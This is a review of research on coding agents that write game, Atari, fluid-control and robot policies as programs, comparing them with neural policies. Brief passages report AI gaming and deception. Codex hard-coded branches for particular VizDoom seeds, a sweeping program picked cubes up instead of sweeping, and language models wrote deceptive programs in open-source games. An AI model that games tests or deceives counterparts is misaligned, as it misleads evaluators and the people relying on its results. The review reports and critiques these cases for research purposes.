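*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a pool of programs without calculating an equilibrium. A language model writes a new program based on the three in the pool rated highest under Elo, the system used in chess. In another call, a language model reviews records of the new program's matches and suggests repairs. The program joins the pool once it wins 60% of its matches against opponents from the pool.

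The pool is supposed to supply varied opponents, but the published formula would hardly ever do so. It picks an opponent with rating $R_A$ with probability

$$p_A = \frac{e^{R_A}}{\sum_k e^{R_k}}$$

Elo ratings run into the hundreds or thousands. Without rescaling, an opponent rated just 10 points higher than another would be $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely to be picked, so nearly every match would be against the top-rated program. The actual code may rescale the ratings first.

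The only test of PolicyEvolve was a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. After 20 rounds, the evolved program won every match against a random player and three programs written with simpler prompting methods. Lv and colleagues didn't test it against a neural policy. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) calls PolicyEvolve the first framework for evolving programs for multiplayer games, although Sadmine and colleagues used a language model in 2024 to help search for programs that play two-player games.

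### Cooperation between copies of one program

In other games, the players do better by working together. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses two of these, each with ten agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can use a beam to remove rivals from play temporarily. In Cleanup, apples grow only if the river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point for cleaning and gains 1 for an apple, so each agent scores higher if others do the cleaning.

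A language model wrote one program for all ten agents and revised it three times. In some runs, the model received only the average reward per agent as feedback. In others, it also received four other measures, including equality (how evenly the agents share the reward) and sustainability (how late in the episode they collect it on average). The model was told to maximize reward in both cases. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised efficiency, the total reward per step, from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind, and Gemini's results ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 without the measures and from 1.44 to 3.49 with them.

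Gallego's explanation is that opposite faults can produce the same reward. For example, a program with two cleaners and a program with eight might both reach an efficiency of 1. With two, the river is dirty and few apples grow, while with eight there are plenty of apples but few agents left to pick them, and the cleaners lose reward by cleaning. A model given only the efficiency has no basis for deciding whether to add or remove cleaners. The other measures distinguish the two cases, because too few cleaners leads to low sustainability and too many to low equality. Models given these measures wrote programs that adjust the number of cleaners to the pollution, while models given only the reward wrote programs with fixed cleaning roles. Gathering has no such ambiguity, and the extra measures made almost no difference there, with Gemini scoring 4.58 without them and 4.59 with them.

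These programs have a large advantage over most agents in such games because they receive the full state of the grid, including what is outside an agent's view, and can call ready-made pathfinding functions. Gallego's learning baseline was a simple table of action values, so the results don't show how the programs compare with neural policies.

The setup also removes most of the social dilemma. All ten agents run the same program, and its author is trying to raise their average reward, so no agent can gain by leaving the work to the others. The remaining problem is how to divide the work. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) points out that a shared program can do this because it receives each agent's number as input and can use it to make some agents cleaners and others gatherers.

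### Programs that read each other

Code makes another kind of cooperation possible, at least in theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single game both defect and get 1.

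Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This is called a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

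Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra comment would end the cooperation. A program called FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other forever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem rules this out. Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ is provable. If $P$ is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so $P$ is true. This argument is itself a proof of $\Box P \to P$, and the theorem states that

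$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

So $P$ is provable, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects too. Such proofs aren't available for programs in general, because no procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

Lin and colleagues replace the proof with a language model's reading of the code. OpenAI's o4-mini reads one player's program, writes a response to it, and revises the response using error messages and records of play. It does this for each player in turn. In three small coordination games, the players quickly reached the best joint payoff, but this was easy because both always got the same reward and the model only had to find the best entry in a 3×3 table. In a foraging game where two agents must pick up food together, the results were unstable and got worse in the later steps.

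The language model reads the opponent's code while writing each player's program, but the finished program does not. If an opponent later switched to defecting, the program could not respond to the new code, so it lacks the threat that sustains a program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied games in which players do submit programs visible to each other. The language models wrote deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones, so readable code does not guarantee honest play.

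### Writing the simulator instead of the player

In *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, Murphy (2026) argues that code policies can work well in simple environments but are a poor fit for adversarial games. Opponents change their strategies, and choosing a good move often requires looking several moves ahead, which is hard to reduce to fixed rules.

There is good evidence that code policies work in simple environments. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash write code policies for 16 one-player text games. The policies averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 choosing every move with a high level of reasoning. The code scored higher than GPT-5.2 on three games, lower on five and the same on eight, so its higher average came from large margins on those three. It cost almost nothing to run, while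 the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. Lou and colleagues didn't try to write full code policies for two-player games because they expected those games to require search during play.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had the language model write a simulator of the game instead, called a code world model. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), it contains functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, whose turn it is, the payoffs and what each player can see. A planner called Monte Carlo tree search uses the simulator to choose moves. Before each move, it plays out 1,000 possible continuations, trying more continuations of moves that have gone well so far.

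Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each simulator from the rules and five recorded games. Every recorded move tested whether the code predicted the right outcome, and Gemini revised the code until the code passed every test or Gemini had used up 500 calls. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had used a similar accuracy measure. Lehrach and colleagues extended the approach to games with hidden cards by adding a function that generates a possible history consistent with what the player has seen.

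The planner beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its own moves. Many of the planner's wins were forfeits, in which Gemini made an illegal move or failed to produce a move. The table covers the five games with no hidden information, with 200 matches against each opponent.

| Game | Wins over Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins–losses against a planner with the true rules |
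|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 | 67–60 |

The planner outplayed Gemini at connect four and generalized tic-tac-toe, but the backgammon results show only that Gemini couldn't produce legal moves. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither planner was clearly better in any of these games, but that can't be true of backgammon, where theirs lost 185 of 200 games to the other even though its simulator predicted 99.9% of test transitions correctly.

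Gin rummy was too complicated to simulate correctly, and the simulator still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls. The planner beat Gemini at the game because Gemini forfeited nearly every match, and the planner lost narrowly to a player making random legal moves. It also lost to Gemini at Hand of war, a card game that Lehrach and colleagues invented, where it forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost.

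None of this work compares a simulator and planner with a code policy on the same game. The closest comparison is between the planner and a neural policy that Lehrach and colleagues trained inside the simulators using PPO. The planner won all 200 games of connect four, but the network had trained only against a random opponent. Of the games with hidden information, the planner and the network each won two. Murphy's argument is plausible for games like chess, but the rock-paper-scissors and Leduc results show that code policies can do well in some adversarial games.

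Search also removes some of the readability that makes code policies attractive. A person can check the simulator against the rulebook, but the planner chooses a move based on 1,000 simulated continuations. For text games, Murphy considers even the simulator hard to write reliably and recommends code that only checks whether a language model's proposed move is legal. With such a checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

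### When an accurate simulator loses

A planner can play badly even when its simulator passes every test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) added a tiebreak to a small board game: if the game reaches its move limit, the player with more material wins. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without this rule could score 100% on a test of random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions the planner considered. The planner using it still scored 0.404 against a planner with the true rules, where an equal player would score 0.495.

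The chance that a rule comes up in none of $N$ random games is $(1-\text{rarity})^N$, where rarity is the share of random games in which it comes up. Aguilar Martín multiplies this chance by the harm that missing the rule does in play, which is 0.091 for the tiebreak, to get the expected harm. With five recorded games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the chance of missing the tiebreak is $0.975^5 = 88\%$ and the expected harm is 0.08. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8% and the expected harm to 0.007.

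This is less of a danger when the written rules are complete, since the models usually translated the given rules correctly. They did not work out the missing rule even when Aguilar Martín supplied example games that showed it in action. For testing, one game by a competent player can be more useful than thousands of random ones. In a hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the program using it then lost every match. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a planner that had the true rules exposed the fault.

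## Coding agents that build and maintain a policy over many trials

In most of the systems so far, a person decided in advance what the language model would see after each attempt, such as a score, a picture or a recorded game. A coding agent can decide this for itself. It can write a script to find out why a policy failed, keep the script, and run it again on later revisions. The policy becomes one file in a project that also holds tests, logs and replays.

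In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) describes arriving at this way of working while looking for policies to test EnvPool, a library of game environments that Weng maintains. The policies had to use little compute, because running a neural network at every check took too much. Weng first asked Codex, which was using GPT-5.4, just to write a strategy that solves the Atari game Breakout. The result was mediocre, and the low score didn't show why. The program might have misunderstood an action, misread the ball's position or followed a poor strategy, or the test might have been faulty.

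Weng then asked Codex to check what each action did, write detectors to locate the objects in the game, write a controller that used the detectors, and play full episodes. Codex logged every trial, made videos, looked for the cause of each failure and revised the code. It then simplified the code and checked that the score hadn't dropped.

Weng calls this process heuristic learning (a heuristic is a hand-written rule) and the whole project a heuristic system. As in reinforcement learning, the agent acts, gets feedback and makes an update, but the update is an edit to the code.

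Hand-written rules have a bad reputation because a rule that fixes one case breaks another, someone adds an exception, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. Weng argues that many such rules were good enough, but maintaining them was too much work for people. A coding agent can rerun the old tests and replays after every edit, so it quickly notices when it has broken a skill, provided the tests cover it. Weng still expects a limit on how much interdependent code an agent can maintain.

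### Breakout, from 387 to 864

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Codex first worked from the console's memory, 128 unlabeled bytes that include the positions of the ball and the paddle. To find these bytes, it located both objects on the screen by color and looked for bytes that changed as they moved. The first controller scored 99, and by 43,303 environment steps a better one scored 387.

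That controller was already good at returning the ball, but Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps and found that the ball was repeating the same path without hitting any more bricks. It added a rule to break the loop, where a person might have kept improving the controller's accuracy. After 1,024 steps without a reward, the paddle aims 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, then 12 to the other side, then 6 to each side. The score rose to 507.

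The next fault involved fast balls that had already dropped to the height of the paddle. The program aimed the paddle at where the ball would be six steps later, which was too far ahead. If the ball was moving 4 pixels sideways per step, the lead was 24 pixels. Codex cut the lead to three steps for fast balls, or 12 pixels in this example, and the score rose to 839.

The last 25 points took more trial and error, and many of Codex's changes did nothing. The remaining fault was in the loop-breaking rule, which could pull the paddle away from the ball when only a few bricks were left. Codex made the offset shrink over the last eight steps before the ball arrived, so an offset of 12 pixels became 6 when the ball was four steps away. This change applied only after the program had cleared the first wall of bricks, at 432 points. Codex also corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement.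 The program then scored 864, the maximum, in all three test episodes.

Codex then replaced the memory readings with detectors that used only the screen image. This version scored 310, then 428. It reached 864, after seven episodes and 14,504 environment steps, once Codex let the offset shrink throughout the game instead of only after the first wall.

Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps. That figure covers only the switch to new detectors, because Codex had already worked out the controller, the loop-breaking rule and the shrinking offset with the memory version. The memory version had used 43,303 steps before it got past a score of 387. The two stages together therefore took at least 57,807 steps, not counting those needed to get from 387 to 864.

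### The same workflow on 57 Atari games

Breakout may suit this method unusually well because its geometry is simple and its failures are easy to see on video. Weng therefore ran the workflow on the standard set of 57 Atari games, three times with the console's memory as input and three times with screen images, for a total of 342 separate searches. Each search was limited to 20 million frames and received no human hints. Codex could not train a neural network or read the games' source code.

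Atari scores are on very different scales, so Weng, like Nie and colleagues, converts them to a human-normalized score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

In Breakout, random play scores about 2 and the human player about 30, so a score of 864 normalizes to roughly 30. A few games like this would dominate an average, so Weng reports the median across games.

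| Policy | Median HNS at about 10 million steps | Median HNS in the final comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, screen images | 0.81 | |
| Codex, console memory | 0.59 | |
| Codex, better input for each game | | 0.83 |
| PPO2 (OpenAI's version of PPO) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CleanRL's version of PPO | 0.92 | 0.98 |

At one million steps, Codex was well ahead of both versions of PPO, with medians of 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory, but both versions had overtaken it by ten million steps. The final figure of 0.83 also favors Codex because it uses the better input for each game, chosen after the scores were known. Its lead of 0.03 over PPO2 means little, since PPO2's median differs by 0.08 between the two comparisons. It is still remarkable that programs without any neural network came this close to PPO across 57 games.

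The median does not show how badly the programs did on some games. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. On Montezuma's Revenge, which has long routes and rare rewards, Codex's best run scored 400 by replaying a fixed route. The programs did relatively well on games including Asterix, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis.

As in the PromptPO study, counting environment steps leaves out the cost of running the language model. Weng doesn't report that cost, so the results don't show that the programs were cheaper to produce than the networks.

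### A walking robot that plans as it runs

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints. Codex's first program moved each joint in a repeating wave, with the left and right legs out of step, and had a mean return of 2,292. Steering corrections and better-shaped waves raised this to 3,162. A broad search over the gait's parameters didn't reliably improve on this score, so Codex switched to a different kind of program. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that success on a benchmark of 16 environments depended on finding the right mechanism for a task as well as refining it.

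The new program keeps the gait but looks ahead before every step. In one version, it tries 48 short sequences of small corrections to the gait, running each for eight steps in a copy of the physics simulator. It applies the first correction from the best sequence, observes the result and plans again, starting from the rest of the old plan. After more tuning, the program averaged 6,005.5 over five episodes. Weng says this is in the common range for neural policies.

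However, the Ant program has information that a typical trained network lacks, because it can simulate an action before taking it. With 48 sequences of eight steps, it simulates 384 steps for each real one, or 384,000 in a 1,000-step episode. Five test episodes with this planner added only 5,000 steps to the log, so Weng's step counts leave out the simulated ones. It would be fairer to compare the program with another planner that had the same simulator. On a physical robot, the program's predictions would be only as accurate as its physics model of the machine.

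Weng's program for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, also plans as it runs and averaged 11,836.7. The controller from *Code to Control*, which doesn't plan, scored 3,959 on HalfCheetah. PromptPO, whose prompt left out the physics, did worse than neural policies on most MuJoCo tasks. The programs differ in other ways, but access to a simulator probably explains much of the gap.

Codex also wrote a program for VizDoom, a first-person shooter, that finds enemies and supplies by their color on the screen. Early versions had branches for particular seeds, which Codex had to remove. The final version averaged 557 over ten seeds, but Weng doesn't compare it with a neural policy.

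### A stricter comparison in fluid control

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested heuristic learning on 13 simulations in which a controller uses devices such as jets or heaters to change how a fluid moves, for example to reduce drag. The agents, mainly Codex with GPT-5.5, could not read hidden variables, use a neural network, or copy the simulator to look ahead. They had the same number of environment steps as the reinforcement-learning baselines, counting steps in trials they abandoned early.

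The best program beat the best neural policy in eight environments, matched it in two and lost in three. This is better evidence for heuristic learning than the Ant result because the programs and neural policies had the same observations and budget. Garnier and colleagues also report that Codex cost an average of $11.90 per environment, while Weng leaves out model costs.

One of the programs shows how having the code can help an engineer. It controls five jets that are meant to flatten the waves in a thin film of liquid flowing down a surface. For each jet, the program measures the shape of the wave upstream and waits 11 steps before acting on it, so that the wave has time to arrive. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets to ten, Codex kept the same formula and changed a few constants, including the delay, which it cut to 8 steps. After about 500 episodes of adjustment, the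 program outperformed the best neural baseline with ten jets as well.

Another program reduces the drag on a cylinder. It scored slightly below the best neural policy over the standard 80 steps. Over 400 steps, the PPO policy gradually lost control, while the program stayed stable. A network trained with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, also stayed stable, so this stability isn't unique to code.

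### What the environment's source code adds

Weng and Garnier's team did not give the agents access to the environment's inner workings, whereas Zhang and colleagues let Codex, with GPT-6 Astra, read the environment's source code, which they call a readable world model. The finished programs received only the same observations as the neural policies.

The 16 test tasks were battles in the strategy game StarCraft, small cooperation games, grid mazes and control problems such as lunar landing. Codex could use up to 1,600 episodes to develop each program, counting failed attempts. The programs outperformed the standard neural baseline on 15 tasks. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the program won 85% of the time and the neural baseline won 95%.

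Some of the target scores used to compare how many environment steps each method needed were very low. On the harder of two walking tasks, the target return was −99, roughly the score for falling over almost immediately. Codex reached it with a tenth of PPO's steps, but its final programs averaged only −13.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment without giving the agent the environments' source code. The agent scored higher with the code on eight tasks, lower on three and the same on five, and most of the differences were small. The largest difference was on the easier walking task, where the return averaged 296 with the code and 236 without it. These environments are well known, so GPT-6 Astra has presumably seen their source code in training, which would make the two conditions more similar than they appear. The agent could also learn a lot by running programs and looking at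 the results.

Giving an agent the environment's source code can make its program more efficient even when the success rate doesn't change. One maze has four rooms, and each internal wall has exactly one opening. Codex learned this from the source code and wrote a program that marks the rest of a wall as solid once it has found the opening. The program averaged 28.4 actions per maze. Programs written without access to the source code also solved every maze, but they averaged 34.4 actions because they explored places where no door could be.

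Access to the source code mattered much more when the agent had only recorded data and couldn't run its programs. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm has to complete four tasks, such as moving a kettle. With a dataset that contained few complete demonstrations, the programs finished all four tasks in 92% of episodes with source access and 3% without. The recorded rewards showed that the arm had completed a task, but not which one. The source code gave the target position of each object, so Codex could work out which recorded actions belonged to which task.

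Precise movement remained difficult even with source access. On a standard set of nine walking and running datasets, where 100 is roughly expert level, the programs averaged 60 and the best neural baseline averaged 81. On tasks for a robot hand, the programs averaged 17, while a network that only copied the recorded actions averaged 35.

Codex chose one program for a two-legged walker partly because the program accurately predicted the recorded actions in states that led to high returns. But when Zhang and colleagues ran it, it scored 3.7 out of 100, and the walker moved backward in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Accurate predictions in good states help little if the walker never reaches those states. NDPS had dealt with this by running each program and collecting new data, but the rules of this experiment prohibited both.

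The programs also transferred poorly to some new conditions. Codex adapted the program for eight marines against nine to other army sizes, using the source code but running no tests. The adapted programs won 94% of battles with ten marines against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. Developing a program with source access cost between about $1 and $26 per task.

### Deciding what to move and how to move it

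In task and motion planning, a robot has to choose which objects to move and in what order, and find movements that avoid collisions. The two problems depend on each other. For example, the nearest box may be a poor first choice because the arm has no room to grasp it. Engineers normally solve such problems with planners that rely on hand-written descriptions of actions, objects and motions.

In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 28 simulated environments of this kind. Each agent received a description of the task, a simulator it could reset and step through, and $20 of model use. It had Python with two numerical libraries but no internet access, and in the main experiment it couldn't see the simulator's source code.

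The agent had to return a single program that worked for different numbers and arrangements of objects. Merler and colleagues ran each agent five times per environment. They tested every finished program on 100 new instances, with no language model involved and a limit of 60 seconds per instance.

| Method | Success where a planner exists (16 environments) | Success on all 28 | All 28 with source code |
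|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered planners | 47% | | |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | | |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 82% | 74% | 84% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% | 95% |

The planners solve each instance from scratch, while a program can use shortcuts that work throughout one environment. This also made the programs faster. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged half a second of computation per instance, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

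Freedom to experiment seems to have mattered more than access to the source code. In an older method, Opus 5 received the source code and the same $20 budget but could not run anything itself. It submitted programs and got back standard messages, such as an error or the number of an instance that a program had failed to solve. Its programs succeeded 28% of the time.

In an environment with a shelf, for example, an agent running Opus 5 needed to know exactly where the robot's hand was, but the simulator reported only the positions of objects. The agent had the robot pick up a cube and moved the arm into different poses, using the cube as a marker. It then fitted six numbers to the results, which reduced the error in its model of the arm from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm.

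Results sometimes varied widely between runs. Opus 5's programs for the shelf environment succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, and the agent that wrote the worst one never worked out which shelf the cubes belonged on. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, and each of its programs for this environment succeeded at least 98% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra also got some goals wrong. In one environment, a robot had to sort cubes into bins, and the agent had to infer which bin each cube belonged in. It chose a rule based on the order in which the simulator listed the cubes, which worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. With the source code, the programs could look up the correct bin for each cube, and their success rate rose from 43% to 95%.

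Sweeping and pouring many small objects remained the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded 3% of the time on a simple sweeping task and 14% on three-dimensional scooping and pouring. On another sweeping task, its best program solved every instance by picking up the cubes instead of sweeping them.

Source access also slowed GPT-6 Astra's successful programs from 1.3 to 50 milliseconds per action, because many of them called the simulator's own code while choosing an action, much as Weng's Ant program did. Merler and colleagues gave every program the exact position of every object, so the results don't show how well this approach would work with a camera.

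### Unfamiliar partners and opponents

The tests described so far involve one agent developing a program for a fixed environment. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The agents couldn't read the simulator's source code, and they had to keep a ledger of the idea behind each revision, its test results and the reason for keeping or rejecting it.

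One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare meals together. On one kitchen layout, neural policies trained with copies of themselves scored 172 with those copies but only 36 with a policy from another training run, because each pair had developed habits that policies from other runs did not share. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own copies and 191 with programs from separate runs. Coding agents had the best scores with partners from separate runs on all six layouts. Programs written by the same model may resemble one another, but Chirra and colleagues report that the programs also worked across different families of models.

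Agents had more trouble in games against opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 games from a university programming competition and 1,920 programs that people had submitted over the years. Each agent could play 128 matches against opponents it chose and have its program ranked against all opponents 16 times. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 finished first in six games. None of the seven agents finished first in the other six, most of which have longer and more complicated rules.

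GLM-5.3, a weaker model than Opus 5.5, climbed from 41st to second in Dorado, a game about mining gold and training heroes. Its heroes were crowding into the same mine, where extra miners add nothing, so it spread them out. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes then took it from 14th to third. Other changes made its play much worse, and two would have dropped it to 43rd and 46th if it had not gone back to its best version.

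More trials didn't always help. Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's budget on four games in which it had done poorly. It improved from 26th to 19th in one and from ninth to sixth in another, but made no progress in the other two. The information it received about each match seems to have mattered too. In all three games they tested, detailed replays led to better programs than reports of only whether the program had won. In one game, GLM-5.3 stalled at 26th while studying its own matches, but a separate run that studied only other players' matches reached 15th.

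## Robot and game programs that call neural networks

Merler and colleagues gave their robot programs the exact position of every object. A robot in a kitchen has to work those positions out from camera images, and a 640×480 color image is a grid of 921,600 numbers. Nobody can write down which combinations of those numbers represent a cup. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran more than 470,000 simulated trials of robots that combine programs with neural networks. Vision-language models (language models that also accept images) tended to rely on rules such as color thresholds when they wrote code straight from raw images. Such a rule can find a red cube on a gray table, but it can fail when there is a shadow or a red mug.

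Tasks that involve physical contact are also hard to program. A program can bring a plug to the front of a socket with a little geometry, but pushing it in depends on friction, how the cable bends and errors of a millimeter, so the robot has to keep correcting itself. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes written programs as still brittle at such tasks, including insertion and pouring.

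The main alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. VLAs move robots smoothly, but often only in situations close to their training data. Lai and colleagues report that a leading VLA, π0.5, succeeds more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but only about a quarter of the time when the objects start in different places.

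In a hybrid system, neural networks find objects, suggest grasps or carry out short skills, while a written program calls the networks in order, does the geometric calculations and selects the next step.

### The first hybrids

The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) traces this approach to Code as Policies, a 2022 system by Liang and colleagues. In that system, a language model wrote Python programs that controlled a robot by calling ready-made functions for seeing and moving. Fu and colleagues object that early systems of this kind relied on functions such as `stack_objs_in_order()`, which do most of the task in one call, so it was hard to tell how much of the success was due to the language model.

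Voyager, from 2023, applied the idea to Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote JavaScript for one task at a time and saved working programs to a library, so later programs could build on them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* that Voyager worked from a text description of the game, not from the screen. It therefore did not need to interpret images.

### Stacking a cube, call by call

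Fu and colleagues print a program that puts a red cube on a green one. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
red_pos, red_size = get_object_pose("red cube")
green_pos, green_size = get_object_pose("green cube")
place = green_pos + [0, 0, red_size.z/2 + green_size.z/2]
grasp_pos, grasp_angle = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(grasp_pos, grasp_angle)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(place, pointing_down)
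open_gripper()
```

| Call | What a reader can check | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| `get_object_pose` | The object's name, and the geometry that turns pixels into a position | Why the network marked those pixels |
| `place = ...` | Everything | Nothing |
| `sample_grasp_pose` | That the robot will grasp the red cube and not the green one | Why the network prefers one grasp to another |
| `goto_pose` | The destination | Little, since a conventional solver finds the joint angles |
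| `close_gripper`, `open_gripper` | When the fingers close and open | Whether they are holding anything |

The first call does the most work. Programs that use lower-level functions have to spell it out. A segmentation network, SAM 3, marks the pixels that match the words "red cube", and a depth camera gives the distance $z$ to each one. The program then calculates how far each point is to the right of the camera's axis:

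$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f_x}$$

Here $u$ is the pixel's column, $c_x$ the column at the center of the image and $f_x$ the camera's focal length in pixels. With $u = 380$, $c_x = 320$, $z = 0.8$ meters and $f_x = 600$, the point is 0.08 meters to the right. A reader can check all of this except the choice of pixels. If SAM 3 marks the wrong cube, the formula still gives that cube's position accurately.

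The third line is easy to check. If the red cube is 4 cm tall and the green one 5 cm, the center of the red cube should be 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 cm above the center of the green one. But the program sends the gripper to that point, which is correct only if the gripper holds the cube at its center. If it holds the cube 1 cm higher, this position would put the bottom of the red cube 1 cm below the top of the green one. The program also never checks whether the gripper picked anything up.

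Qwen 2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, wrote this program after Fu and colleagues had trained it further on robot tasks. Before that training, it wrote a program that moved to the green cube and opened the gripper to release a red cube it had never picked up. A reader can find this bug by reading the code, without running it on a robot.

### How much the ready-made functions contribute

Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. They varied which functions the models' programs could call. The easiest setting offered functions like `get_object_pose` with perfect positions from the simulator. The hardest offered only low-level functions, with camera images and no usage examples. Average success rose with each step toward the easiest setting. In the hardest setting, no model given a single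 attempt matched the programs that human experts wrote with the same functions. The experts' programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, though the experts could debug them first.

Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, which gives the language models more chances to solve a task. Several models write candidate programs, another model call merges them, and the robot runs the result. A vision-language model then describes in words what changed in the scene, and the cycle repeats. Putting the change into words was important, since the coding models did worse when they received the camera images directly than when they had only error messages and printed output.

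CaP-Agent0 needs language models throughout the task, making up to 66 calls per trial according to *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026). It succeeded in 68.3% of trials on the seven tasks, but in only 24% when it had one turn and no description of what had changed. Its programs are closer to plans for the current scene than to code policies under Murphy's distinction.

### Debugging before the robot is in use

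RHO moves this trial and error to an earlier stage. A coding agent develops a repository of Python files, with separate routines for choosing the task, finding objects, grasping and placing. In each round, the agent takes a repository from a pool, edits it, runs it in the simulator and uses a vision-language model to describe what changed. The system keeps the new version only if it earns more reward than its parent on a small sample of trials. The pool retains repositories that are best on at least one trial, even if their average reward is low. At the end, the repository with the highest average reward becomes the policy.

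The finished program can call ordinary movement functions, SAM 3, and a grasp-planning network called Contact-GraspNet. It can also call Molmo, a vision-language model that points to a named object in an image. No language model writes or changes code while the robot works.

On the same seven tasks, the program succeeded in 70.0% of trials. It had 12 more successes in 700 trials than CaP-Agent0, too few to show that it is better, and 70 of the 700 trials had also been used for training. Its main advantage is that it makes fewer model calls. Its 200 rounds of development took 79 hours and cost an estimated $2,821.

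Elmaaroufi and colleagues developed a second program on the standard LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which either moves the objects or changes the instruction so that the robot has to handle a different one. Averaging their results for three groups of tasks gives:

| Success rate | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (a VLA) | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 (a VLA) | 25% | 1% |
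| CaP-Agent0 | 20% | 16% |
| RHO | 39% | 51% |

CaP-Agent0's overall lead over π0.5 comes entirely from the changed instructions. A program has an advantage there because it can pass a new name to `get_object_pose`, while a VLA trained on a fixed set of instructions may repeat the movement it learned. RHO's program still failed in more than half of all trials.

### A graph of skills, rehearsed in simulation

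*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses factory and kitchen jobs in which a robot repeats one task with objects that vary in shape and position. In its system, Graph-as-Policy, language models connect ready-made skills into a graph. The library contains 51 skills, including 15 for perception, 5 for planning grasps and 8 for planning motion. Each skill has specified input and output types, so an automatic check can reject a graph that, for example, sends an image to a skill that requires a position.

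The system then rehearses the graph on many simulated versions of the job. The first graph for making popcorn could turn the stove on and off but usually failed to move the pan, and it succeeded 33% of the time. The simulator showed that the gripper wasn't touching the pan, so the language models changed the grasping skill. They then changed the perception network's prompt so it would look for the pan's handle, and finally adjusted where the robot put the pan down. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and the graph worked in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot. The system rejected any change that lowered the success rate or slowed the robot down on 100 new versions of the job.

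| Method | Standard LIBERO objects | Items and basket moved and swapped | Packing six varied items |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 20% | 18% |
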